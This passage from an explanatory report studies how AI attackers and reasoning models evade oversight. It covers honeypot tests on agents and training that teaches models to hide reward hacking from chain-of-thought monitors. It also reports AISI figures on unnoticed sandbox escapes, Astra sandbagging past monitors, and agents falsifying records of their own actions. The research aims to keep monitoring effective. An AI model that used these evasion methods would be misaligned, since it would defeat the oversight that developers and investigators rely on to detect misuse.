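The models may also have marked more traps because they were less selective than the people, rather than easier to fool. They marked more of the real weaknesses too, finding 77.6% against 44% for the people. The test had no penalty for marking a trap. In a real attack, doing so can alert the defender, and an agent instructed to stay hidden might choose differently.

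The models also saw each snapshot only once. *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers* (hrbrmstr, 2026), an outside review, notes that the models had no tools or memory, so the study measured their judgment about single lines, not how they would conduct a whole attack. Prinos, Brush and Denton work for Horizon3, which sells automated security testing and uses the results to recommend decoys as an alarm system.

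The review also points to a conflict with Tracebit's findings. When Tracebit warned agents in a simulated cloud account that they might face deception, the agents became much less likely to reach the worst outcomes. Tracebit notes that defenders can't use this directly, because attackers write their agents' instructions. An attacker could give the same warning to help an agent avoid honeypots, but the result suggests that a wary agent also achieves less.

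Tracebit later showed that attacking agents can fail because they suspect decoys. In its October tests, it planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys. Four models reached at least one objective in 39 of 40 runs without the report, but in only 2 of 40 with it. Some agents believed the report and stopped early, ignoring targets they could have broken into.

Stronger models may not make this mistake as often. When Tracebit used all nine of its lures together, those four models reached no objective in 40 runs, but OpenAI's Astra still reached one in 8 of 10. Astra took 81 minutes on average instead of 9. Tracebit says more capable models are already harder to deceive.

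## Training experiments: what happens when a model's reasoning is penalised

If training penalizes a model for reasoning that reveals cheating, the model can learn to keep cheating without writing about it. In one experiment, a model trained this way cheated on 86% of its programming answers, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. This is the closest laboratory counterpart to attackers no longer leaving a trace that defenders look for. But training caused the change in this model, and most attackers use a finished model that doesn't learn from being caught.

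### Two ways to avoid a penalty

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that returns the results the tests expect without computing them.

A developer who wants to discourage this can add a CoT monitor to the scoring:

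training reward = task reward − penalty if the monitor flags the reasoning

Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 point, the penalty is also 1 point, and honest attempts pass 30% of the time. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average and open cheating earns nothing, but cheating that the monitor doesn't detect scores highest because it keeps the full point.

The model can learn to get past a monitor without knowing that the monitor exists, because its reasoning varies a little from one attempt to the next and training reinforces whatever scored well. Spammers had to read the filter's rules or send themselves test messages to learn what would get through.

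Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, using programming tasks that a model could pass by getting around the tests. Monitoring worked substantially better when it covered the model's reasoning than when it covered only the outputs. But when the monitor's verdict counted toward the reward, signs of cheating could disappear from the reasoning faster than the cheating itself declined. Because of this result, OpenAI has a policy against grading the chain of thought directly when it trains reasoning models.

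*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) reports the same behavior in a much smaller model. The researchers gave the model difficult mathematics problems and a scoring program designed to accept any negative number as correct. A monitor checked the reasoning for signs that the model was exploiting this flaw. The model learned to write what looked like a genuine solution and then give a negative answer.

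The 86% figure comes from a follow-up study, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor, then used hidden tests to detect cheating. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the cheating answers and 2.9% of the others. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, so a flag had become slight evidence that the model *hadn't* cheated. The researchers chose this version of the model because it cheated often and hid it, so the result shows how bad the problem can get but is little evidence of how often it occurs.

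### Two companies did it by accident

OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company had graded the reasoning in some training runs for released models, despite the policy against doing so. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models, but not GPT-5.5. The company found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure.

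Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the reward function had access to the reasoning in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

Redwood, an AI safety research group, also examined OpenAI's evidence. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with the company but describes a change that its tests could have missed. The faulty grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts. Suppose the model mentioned a harmful goal in 0.1% of those and got a lower score each time:

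0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015, or 15 attempts per million

The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while its average score on monitorability tests stayed the same. Redwood thinks this is unlikely, and puts the chance that the training suppressed something concerning at roughly 3%. But the loss would matter, because these rare, revealing statements are what defenders would most like to find in an attacker's logs.

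Redwood also expects that penalising reasoning would mainly change what a model tends to write when it doesn't need to, and would do little to help it solve hard problems without writing. If so, a penalty would first remove the reasoning a model writes out of habit.

### Rewards that never touched the reasoning

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) found that supervising only a model's outputs can still make its reasoning less revealing, and that the effect can carry over to tasks outside the training. Redwood Research suggests a possible cause in Anthropic's models, which is that they don't sharply separate reasoning from answers. If a model is trained to leave something out of its answers, it may leave it out of its reasoning too. Redwood Research considers it very plausible that this spillover has affected OpenAI's models more than the accidental grading did.

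*Reasoning under pressure* (MacDermott and colleagues, 2025) compared training incentives, controlling for changes in the models' task accuracy. Incentives that worked against the monitor made the models harder to monitor. Rewarding a model when the monitor judged it correctly produced only limited and inconsistent gains. Anwar and colleagues suspect that a right-or-wrong signal gives the model too little information about what it should write instead.

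A badly designed reward can make a model's reasoning misleading even when training involves no monitor. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models with instructions that conflicted with the reward. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but only answers that exceeded it earned a reward. The models learned to write answers up to three times too long while their reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

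Across three such tasks, the models did what the faulty reward favored 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on the correct reward. A monitor reading their reasoning flagged only 18% of the violations, even though the training had not punished the models for being open. Their reasoning discussed what the prompt asked for, while the training had changed their behavior.

This resembles the GTG-1002 case, in which attackers told Claude that it was testing defenses for a legitimate company. A false description in the prompt, like the mismatch that training produced in Yan and Hewitt's tests, can make a model's reasoning sound innocent even when the model isn't trying to hide anything.

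Yan and Hewitt partly reversed the damage. They had another model examine a range of attempts and their scores, then describe what it guessed the reward actually favored. With that description in the prompt during training, the models began to state the real aim in their reasoning. One wrote, "We need to produce buggy solution". Monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points on average, depending on the measure.

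### When the penalty falls on the output

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small model with penalties on its output. Their experiment is in one way a closer match for comments in a payload, which are also part of a model's output. The model wrote no chain of thought. In its programming tasks, it could cheat by overwriting the function that tested its code. A larger model judged each answer, and answers that looked like cheating lost reward.

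Most runs still ended in cheating, and the cheating answers contained more explanation than before:

| Feature of the cheating answers | Without the judge | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Block of explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Printed test cases with labels | 5% | 21% |
| Share of the code made up of comments | 33% | 26% |

The judge was slightly more likely to miss cheating that came with such explanations, so training had apparently turned them into a way to hide it. The judge also made more mistakes when there were comments, but comments didn't become more common.

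So attackers facing a detector that reads text may write more rather than less, as whoever wrote the React2Shell script may have done by adding the "Educational/Research Purpose Only" disclaimer. A rule that flags any explanatory comment would still catch such code, but a language model that treats the comments as true might let it through.

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that made mistakes at random. Even at 70% accuracy, as at 90%, these limited cheating at least as well as real monitors that started out equally or more accurate. A real monitor repeats the same kinds of mistake, so the model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do when mistakes are random. A published detection rule has the same weakness as a real monitor, because code that gets past it once will get past it again.

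Frequent or heavy penalties suppressed more cheating but more often taught the model to evade the monitor. This fits Morin's advice to use comments to hunt for attacks rather than to block them automatically, because attackers learn much more about what gave them away when they are blocked.

Monitors can still work under this kind of pressure. Wong and colleagues used their findings to redesign monitors for two other tasks, giving medical advice and writing biographies. Some of these monitors brought reward hacking back down to its level before training.

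### A reading of zero

In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) tested whether a falling monitor score means better behavior when a model is trained against that monitor. They used programming problems that each had one visible test and two hidden ones, and counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

Their monitor measured how early the model settled on its answer. It cut the reasoning short, made the model answer immediately and checked whether this matched the answer it had reached with its full reasoning. A model that plans to copy the expected result from the visible test can give that answer from the start, but one solving the problem usually needs to reason first. One version of the monitor cut the reasoning at five points, and the other cut it once, after the first quarter. Attempts that settled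 earlier than others on the same problem lost reward.

Without any monitor, the model cheated in 98% of its answers and the median score was 1, the maximum. With the penalty, the median score was zero in all six runs:

| Monitor | Run | Median score | Answers that cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| Five cuts | 2 | 0 | 94% |
| Five cuts | 3 | 0 | 88% |
| One cut | 1 | 0 | 93% |
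| One cut | 2 | 0 | 13% |
| One cut | 3 | 0 | 9% |

Runs with the same monitor differed only in their random starting conditions. In three of the six runs, the model still cheated most of the time, and the score didn't show which three.

In those runs, the model had learned to stall. In one, all 128 answers that Zhou and Tao examined began with the same remark about carefully reading the test cases, and the copied result came after the monitor had made its cuts.

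A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, gave near-zero scores from the first recorded step, while the model went on to cheat in 95% to 97% of its answers. The monitor had worked when Zhou and Tao tested it on activity at the end of the code, but during training it read activity at a later point, where it detected nothing. A developer who looked only at the score couldn't have told whether the monitor was broken or the model was behaving well.

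The study is small, with three runs for each monitor, one eight-billion-parameter model and one kind of task. The penalty also made a zero easy to reach, because it always pushed the model toward settling later and didn't check whether the final code cheated. The monitor measured timing, so the result doesn't show how well a model can hide stated intentions from a monitor that reads them. Zhou and Tao also tried a language model that read the reasoning and code, but before training it was no better than chance at spotting cheating, so they left it out of the training runs.

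Even so, six runs are enough to show that models with the same score can behave very differently. Zhou and Tao could tell the runs apart only because they had hidden tests. Defenders who see fewer comments in attack code need an equivalent to those tests, such as honeypot records.

### Rewarding reasoning that says something

*Monitorability Is Trainable* tries to make reasoning more revealing without using a monitor at all. Its method rewards a model when its reasoning helps to predict its own output. The model writes several chains of thought for the same prompt, and each one gets a score:

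score = log P(output | its own reasoning) − log (average of P(output | each chain of thought))

Suppose a model would give a certain answer with probability 0.8 after one chain of thought and 0.2 after another. The average is 0.5, so the first chain scores log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ 0.47 for that answer. If both chains were generic planning that left the probability at 0.5, each would score log(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. The actual method also divides by the length of the output. Averaged over many attempts, the score estimates the mutual information between reasoning and output, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

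Anwar and colleagues added two safeguards. They capped the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning so that training would focus on the rest. They also penalized the model for changing which outputs followed from a given chain of thought, because it could otherwise have raised its score by inventing a private code.

They then tried the method on three models whose reasoning earlier training had made less useful to a monitor.

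The first model had learned to keep its reasoning short, which saves money but leaves out steps. A judge scored how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the shortening had lowered its average score from 3.79 to 3.48. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

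The second was the programming model that cheated in 86% of its answers:

| Further training | Answers that cheated | Cheating caught | Other answers flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.5 |
| Reward for longer reasoning | 64.4% | 3.9% | 3.0% | 1.3 |
| Information reward without the penalty on changed outputs | 10.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 2.7 |
| Full method | 26.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 9.6 |

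The version in the second row produced reasoning about as long as the full method's, but the monitor still caught hardly any of its cheating. This rules out the simplest explanation, that longer reasoning just gives a monitor more to read. The version in the third row cheated least, but it solved only 21% of the problems properly, compared with 49% for the full method.

Much of the improvement came from less cheating, because the model's reasoning more often led it to correct code. The monitor still missed about 63% of the remaining cheating. Combining the cheating and miss rates shows that undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%.

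The third model played a customer-support agent. Its developers had trained it on invented documents that taught it to hide product defects, then on others that described a CoT monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor caught it. Training had never rewarded or penalised its reasoning, and the documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning. Even so, a monitor caught only 40% of the model's denials of defects, which occurred in 56% of the relevant cases. After the new training, the model denied defects in 25% of cases, and the monitor caught 93% of the denials.

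The third model's behavior may matter for attack code too, because it learned from text about monitoring to hide its reasoning, and security companies publish such text when they explain how they recognize AI attackers. If those reports end up in a future model's training data, they could in principle change what it writes even if no attacker reads them. But the experiment used documents written for it that included a threat and a motive for concealment, and a few real reports among trillions of words would probably have a much weaker effect.

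Anwar and colleagues say more work is needed to establish whether the gains survive further training or deliberate evasion. They also haven't applied the method to agents that work through many steps, as an attacking agent does. For now, the results show that a loss of monitorability can be at least partly reversed if the developer wants to.

### When an attacker's model would feel this pressure

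An attacker who downloads a model or pays for access gets one that has already been trained. If a defender blocks a payload because of a comment the model wrote in it, the model doesn't change, and it will write as many comments in a new session. To reduce them, the attacker has to notice the problem and change the instructions, the harness or the model. The training experiments therefore provide little evidence about how quickly explanatory comments in payloads will become less common.

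The closest thing to this pressure in a real attack is an agent that can see the defender's verdict. The Russian group's agents rebuilt their malware until security products stopped flagging it, much as training searches for a version of a model that will pass. Their model stayed the same, however, and would have to repeat the search next time unless the operator saved the result.

If a company used a misuse monitor's verdicts to train its models, the models might learn to leave criminal purposes out of their reasoning while still helping with the crime. The change would reach every customer at once, including attackers, and the company would lose the evidence it is best placed to see. The change could also spread to later models if they are trained on the outputs of earlier ones, as Redwood Research notes OpenAI sometimes does. Korbak and colleagues had already urged developers to consider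 how their training decisions affect monitorability.

Attackers could also retrain an open-weight model themselves. Zhou and Tao's ten runs took about 200 hours of processor time on data-center chips, or 20 hours each, though a model large enough to run a serious attack would take far more. It is less clear what attackers would gain, because no provider reads the reasoning of a model on a private computer. They would only be hiding it from investigators who later find the logs. Comments in payloads reach the victim, but an operator can try to remove those with an instruction or a simple program, without any training.

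Retraining could still make an attacker's model less readable as a side effect. If someone rewarded an open-weight model only for successful break-ins while the prompt described an authorized test, they would create much the same mismatch between prompt and reward as Yan and Hewitt did. The model might keep writing about the test while learning to do whatever the reward favored, and an investigator reading its logs would then find a plausible account of honest work.

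## Whether models can keep their reasoning out of the text, and how this changed in 2026

An attacker who can't retrain a model could try telling it to leave anything revealing out of its reasoning. In March 2026 that would rarely have worked, because even the best of 13 models followed instructions about its reasoning only 15.4% of the time. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed them in 61% of moderately long chains of thought, and it could solve much harder problems than earlier models without writing any reasoning. So AI providers may lose evidence even if no attacker tries to hide it. Comments in attack code could stay as common as they are now, because they depend on how models write programs.

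### Telling a model what not to write

CoT controllability is how well a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that test this. Each task pairs a problem from an established benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to avoid certain keywords, write only in lower case or add a given word to every sentence. Following the instruction only in the final answer doesn't count.

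The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Models often remarked in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so their failures didn't come from misunderstanding the task.

The agents told to give a false name in the honeypot tests showed that instructions about output can work much better than instructions about reasoning. Giving one false name is easier than keeping a word out of pages of reasoning, so the comparison isn't fair. But a request to leave comments out of a payload is also an instruction about output, so low CoT controllability is no reason to think it would fail.

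In the two open-weight families that OpenAI compared, larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, though the gain tapered off at larger sizes. Models that reasoned for longer had less control. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems also reduced control, and one small model's score fell by more than a factor of ten. The last two findings looked reassuring, because developers were making models reason for longer and training them more.

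Models scored only slightly higher when told that someone was monitoring them. An automated search found prompts that raised scores on the instructions used in the search, but the gains transferred poorly to new instructions, such as writing without spaces between words.

These tests measure hiding only indirectly. Avoiding a keyword that naturally comes up in solving a problem may be harder than leaving out a motive the model doesn't need to mention. OpenAI acknowledged that its tests might overestimate or underestimate controllability, and it didn't know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

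### A model that became less open without being told to hide

A model with more control over its reasoning might still be open about what it is doing. Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* by training OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b to be more controllable. The training examples were solutions to mathematics problems, rewritten in the voices of different characters, and none involved a monitor or anything to hide.

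The researchers then gave the model a main task and a hidden side task. Another model, GPT-5.5, monitored the chain of thought for signs of the side task. They scored the results with this formula:

score = share of completed side tasks caught × share of ordinary runs correctly left alone

A monitor that flags everything scores zero, because it leaves no ordinary runs alone. Yong and colleagues set their monitor to flag about 5% of ordinary runs. If that rate held throughout the test, dividing each score by 0.95 gives the approximate share of side tasks it caught:

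| Model | Average score | Side tasks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.94 | 99% |
| After the training, with no instruction to hide | 0.68 | 72% |
| After the training, told to hide | 0.22 | 23% |

The instruction to hide had little effect on the original model, which is consistent with the CoT-Control results. The trained model often completed the side task without mentioning it, even without that instruction. It also wrote less reasoning overall, but it was harder to monitor even when the researchers compared chains of thought of similar length.

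Reasoning the model needed was harder to hide. Without an instruction to hide, the trained model scored 0.16 below the original on physics side tasks it could solve without written reasoning, but only 0.07 below on those that required it. On difficult programming side tasks, the monitor still worked well even when the model had been told to hide. This supports the distinction Korbak and colleagues drew between needed and habitual reasoning, which Yong and colleagues also credit to 2025 work by Emmons and colleagues.

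The team repeated the training with a larger open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, and tested it as an agent in simulated workplaces. In one case, the agent secretly set up automatic email deletion while its reasoning covered only its assigned task. The original model wrote openly about the deletion. Both models had to issue the command, so a monitor that read their actions could have seen it.

Longer runs were easier to monitor. The score approached 1 when the agent needed many steps and had no instruction to hide. A cyberattack can take hundreds of commands, which should help a monitor. But the attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign split their work into small tasks, which might keep each chain of thought short enough for a model to control.

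The same control can make a model more open. When the researchers told the trained model to state hidden aims or outside influences in its reasoning, its score returned to about the original level on one science test and rose above it on another. A provider could add this instruction to its own service, but an attacker running the model privately would have no reason to.

These models show what can happen after unusual training, but not how often ordinary models conceal things. Yong and colleagues don't know why learning to write in different voices made the models less open. Developers commonly train a model's answers to have a particular personality, and the researchers warn that doing the same to its reasoning could accidentally make the model harder to monitor.

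### What the tests found by the end of the year

In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduced a report on how oversight of AI might weaken, based on 25 interviews with experts. AISI then used its tests of unreleased models to track the properties that make models monitorable. On 2 December, AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

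The next table combines figures from that report, as summarised by a Chinese news site in 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), with OpenAI's own figures for controllability from the GPT-6 Astra system card:

| Test | Earlier models | Recent models |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions about reasoning followed, in chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% | GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
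| Hardest mathematics solved without written reasoning, by the time a strong student needs | At most about 6 minutes | GPT-6 Astra about 40 minutes |
| Attempts to escape a sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | Claude Mythos 5.2 45%, "Derwent" 32% |

A token is a word or part of a word, so the chains of thought in the first row are roughly 600 to 900 words long. Comparing models at the same length matters because shorter reasoning is easier to control. Astra tends to write less than earlier models, so the practical difference may be larger than the row shows.

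AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The test doesn't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

The mathematics result is a large jump. Yong and colleagues cite research by Gould and colleagues (2026) in which the length of task that models could do without written reasoning roughly doubled each year. At that rate, going from 6 to 40 minutes would take:

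log₂(40 / 6) ≈ 2.7 years

But some of the jump may not be real. When AISI gave a lower estimate for Astra in September, it warned that the model might have seen some of the test problems during training. The December figure could be too high for the same reason.

The sandbox result concerns actions rather than hidden reasoning, because the monitor read only what the agents did. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The 45% rate of unnoticed escape comes from the weakest simulated sandbox and a version of Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards. It also excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. With those included, the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45).

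The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. OpenAI had also found that monitors reading only actions worked better on Astra than on its earlier models. So a provider that can no longer read a model's reasoning may still catch an attack, especially a complicated one, from the model's commands.

AISI still considers monitoring useful but, according to 凤凰网, sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

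### Astra when someone is watching

OpenAI tested whether Astra would use its greater control to avoid a monitor. When Astra was given a harmful task and knew that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it shortened its reasoning disproportionately and sometimes avoided detection. When explicitly told to do badly on a test without revealing that this was deliberate, it could get past even monitors designed to catch deliberate underperformance. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra doing this.

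In another test, however, Astra solved secret mathematics problems alongside its main task, and a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. OpenAI took this as evidence that Astra can't disguise complex reasoning as ordinary text on another subject. The company therefore thinks models can evade monitors mostly on harmful tasks that they can do without written reasoning.

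That limit may be too optimistic for cyberattacks. Like the models in Bürger and colleagues' medical tests, an agent might write out the hard steps and leave out the revealing part, such as a decision to destroy the backups. Detection was easier in the mathematics test because the monitor was looking for mathematics, and the secret problems couldn't be solved without it.

Astra's reasoning was no more revealing than usual when OpenAI told it to be easy to monitor, though it was less revealing when OpenAI told it to be hard to monitor. This differs from the results with gpt-oss-20b, so asking a model to be easy to monitor may not work with the most capable models.

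### Why stronger models write less

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) looked for causes at several stages of a model's development. It used two measures, the ability to solve problems without written reasoning and CoT controllability. Neither directly shows whether a monitor will catch a misbehaving model. But both changed in ways that are worse for monitoring, for reasons connected with making models more capable, and OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

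Models got better at solving problems without written reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text during its initial training, before developers turn it into an assistant:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the actual next token)

A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and an improved model that always gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. The improved model has learned more about which tokens tend to follow others, including the results of reasoning that an earlier model might have had to write out.

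draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, compiled further evidence that lower perplexity goes with more ability to work without written reasoning. Correlation alone can't prove the cause, since models with lower perplexity also tend to be newer and larger. For a forecast this hardly matters, because developers keep trying to lower perplexity in any case. draganover wants all leading developers to publish the relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

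OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI said that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with the company's earlier models. In the March study, reinforcement learning greatly reduced one model's controllability, but that model was small and trained only on mathematics, while Astra learned from a much wider range of tasks.

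Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested that this is because newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between the text they train and the reasoning they try to leave alone. A model could then learn to control its reasoning as a by-product of learning to communicate, even if developers never penalize the reasoning itself.

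Developers may be able to slow the decline or partly reverse it. Anwar and colleagues used their training method to repair models that had become hard to monitor. They also tried it on models whose reasoning had not been damaged, and monitors reading that reasoning became better at predicting unsafe responses. But nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra, and developers would have to choose to use it.

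### The dispute over Astra's design

In the first days of September, The Information reported that Astra used a technique called recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. A model with recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, goes through some of its layers more than once for each new token. This lets it take more steps in sequence before it has to write anything:

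steps per token = layers + repeated layers × extra passes

For example, a 100-layer model that repeats 50 of its layers once takes 150 steps per token. If the extra steps are enough to solve part of a problem, the model no longer has to write that part down.

The report alarmed many AI safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that what it described might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. The looping seemed limited, but Greenblatt feared that OpenAI or its competitors would keep adding more until models reasoned almost entirely without text.

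Greenblatt's evidence came partly from a real attack. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) describes how an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, to get the answers to a benchmark test. Greenblatt worked on the outside investigation and said the investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. Some of the agents had falsified records of their own actions, which would have been much harder to sort out without the reasoning.

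OpenAI disputed The Information's report. The company told Mills that Astra doesn't do its thinking in a hidden layer. It agreed that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but said this was unintentional. Pachocki added that the number of sequential computing steps in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki also said that monitorability was getting worse for reasons that didn't depend on changes in architecture.

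Doubling a model's depth adds few steps compared with a long chain of thought. In the invented example, doubling the depth adds 100 steps, while writing 10,000 tokens gives the same model up to 10,000 × 100, or a million, steps in sequence. A model like this would still need to write out long calculations, though it might stop writing out short ones. Pachocki's statement relieved some critics, including Thomas Larsen, who called the design less bad than first assumed.

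That statement would still allow limited looping. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra is harder to monitor through its reasoning, but the claim about recurrent depth came from The Information. Three months later, draganover still wrote only that Astra was "reportedly" a looped transformer. OpenAI confirmed in November that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text, but this general finding doesn't show how much of Astra's change came from its design.

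The remaining disagreement is about what caused the decline. OpenAI attributes it to a jump in the model's intelligence. Skeptics reply that Astra's ability to work without written reasoning rose too far above the earlier trend for general progress to explain all of it. The possible leak of test problems weakens that argument, but Astra's controllability also rose steeply, which a leak wouldn't explain.

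OpenAI's explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on chains of thought to detect crime. A company can use less looping, but if the decline comes from intelligence itself, other developers' models should show the same decline as they improve, including the open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by several months.

The dispute also showed how little outsiders can check. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) notes that Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability. Under the EU's code of practice, developers report this to the EU's AI Office. OpenAI did publish its unfavorable results, and says it won't accept a further decline beyond a limit it hasn't disclosed unless it has new ways to show that its models are safe.

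### Why comments could outlast the reasoning

None of these changes requires an attacker to do anything. A criminal who switches to a newer model because it is better at hacking may also get one that writes less reasoning. The provider then loses some of its evidence, even though the criminal never thought about monitoring.

The comments in a payload could remain unchanged, because they come from the model's coding habits. The model in Wong and colleagues' training experiment wrote no chain of thought but still commented its code heavily. An agent could decide which database to destroy without writing out its reasoning, then explain the choice in a comment above the command.

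An operator could just as easily remove the comments. The victim would then see only the code, while the provider could still read the plan in the model's reasoning.

The two kinds of text aren't completely independent. A model can read back the comments it has written, so a comment that sets out the next step may help it write the code below. Some of the comments in TuxBot and VoidLink looked like this kind of reasoning. A stronger model might write fewer such comments if it no longer needs them. That wouldn't affect comments that only restate what the code does, since those never helped the model reason.

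Researchers could test how closely written reasoning and code comments are linked by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra, the same harmless programming tasks and counting the comments. If Astra writes far less reasoning but just as many comments, a decline in reasoning is only weak evidence of a decline in comments.
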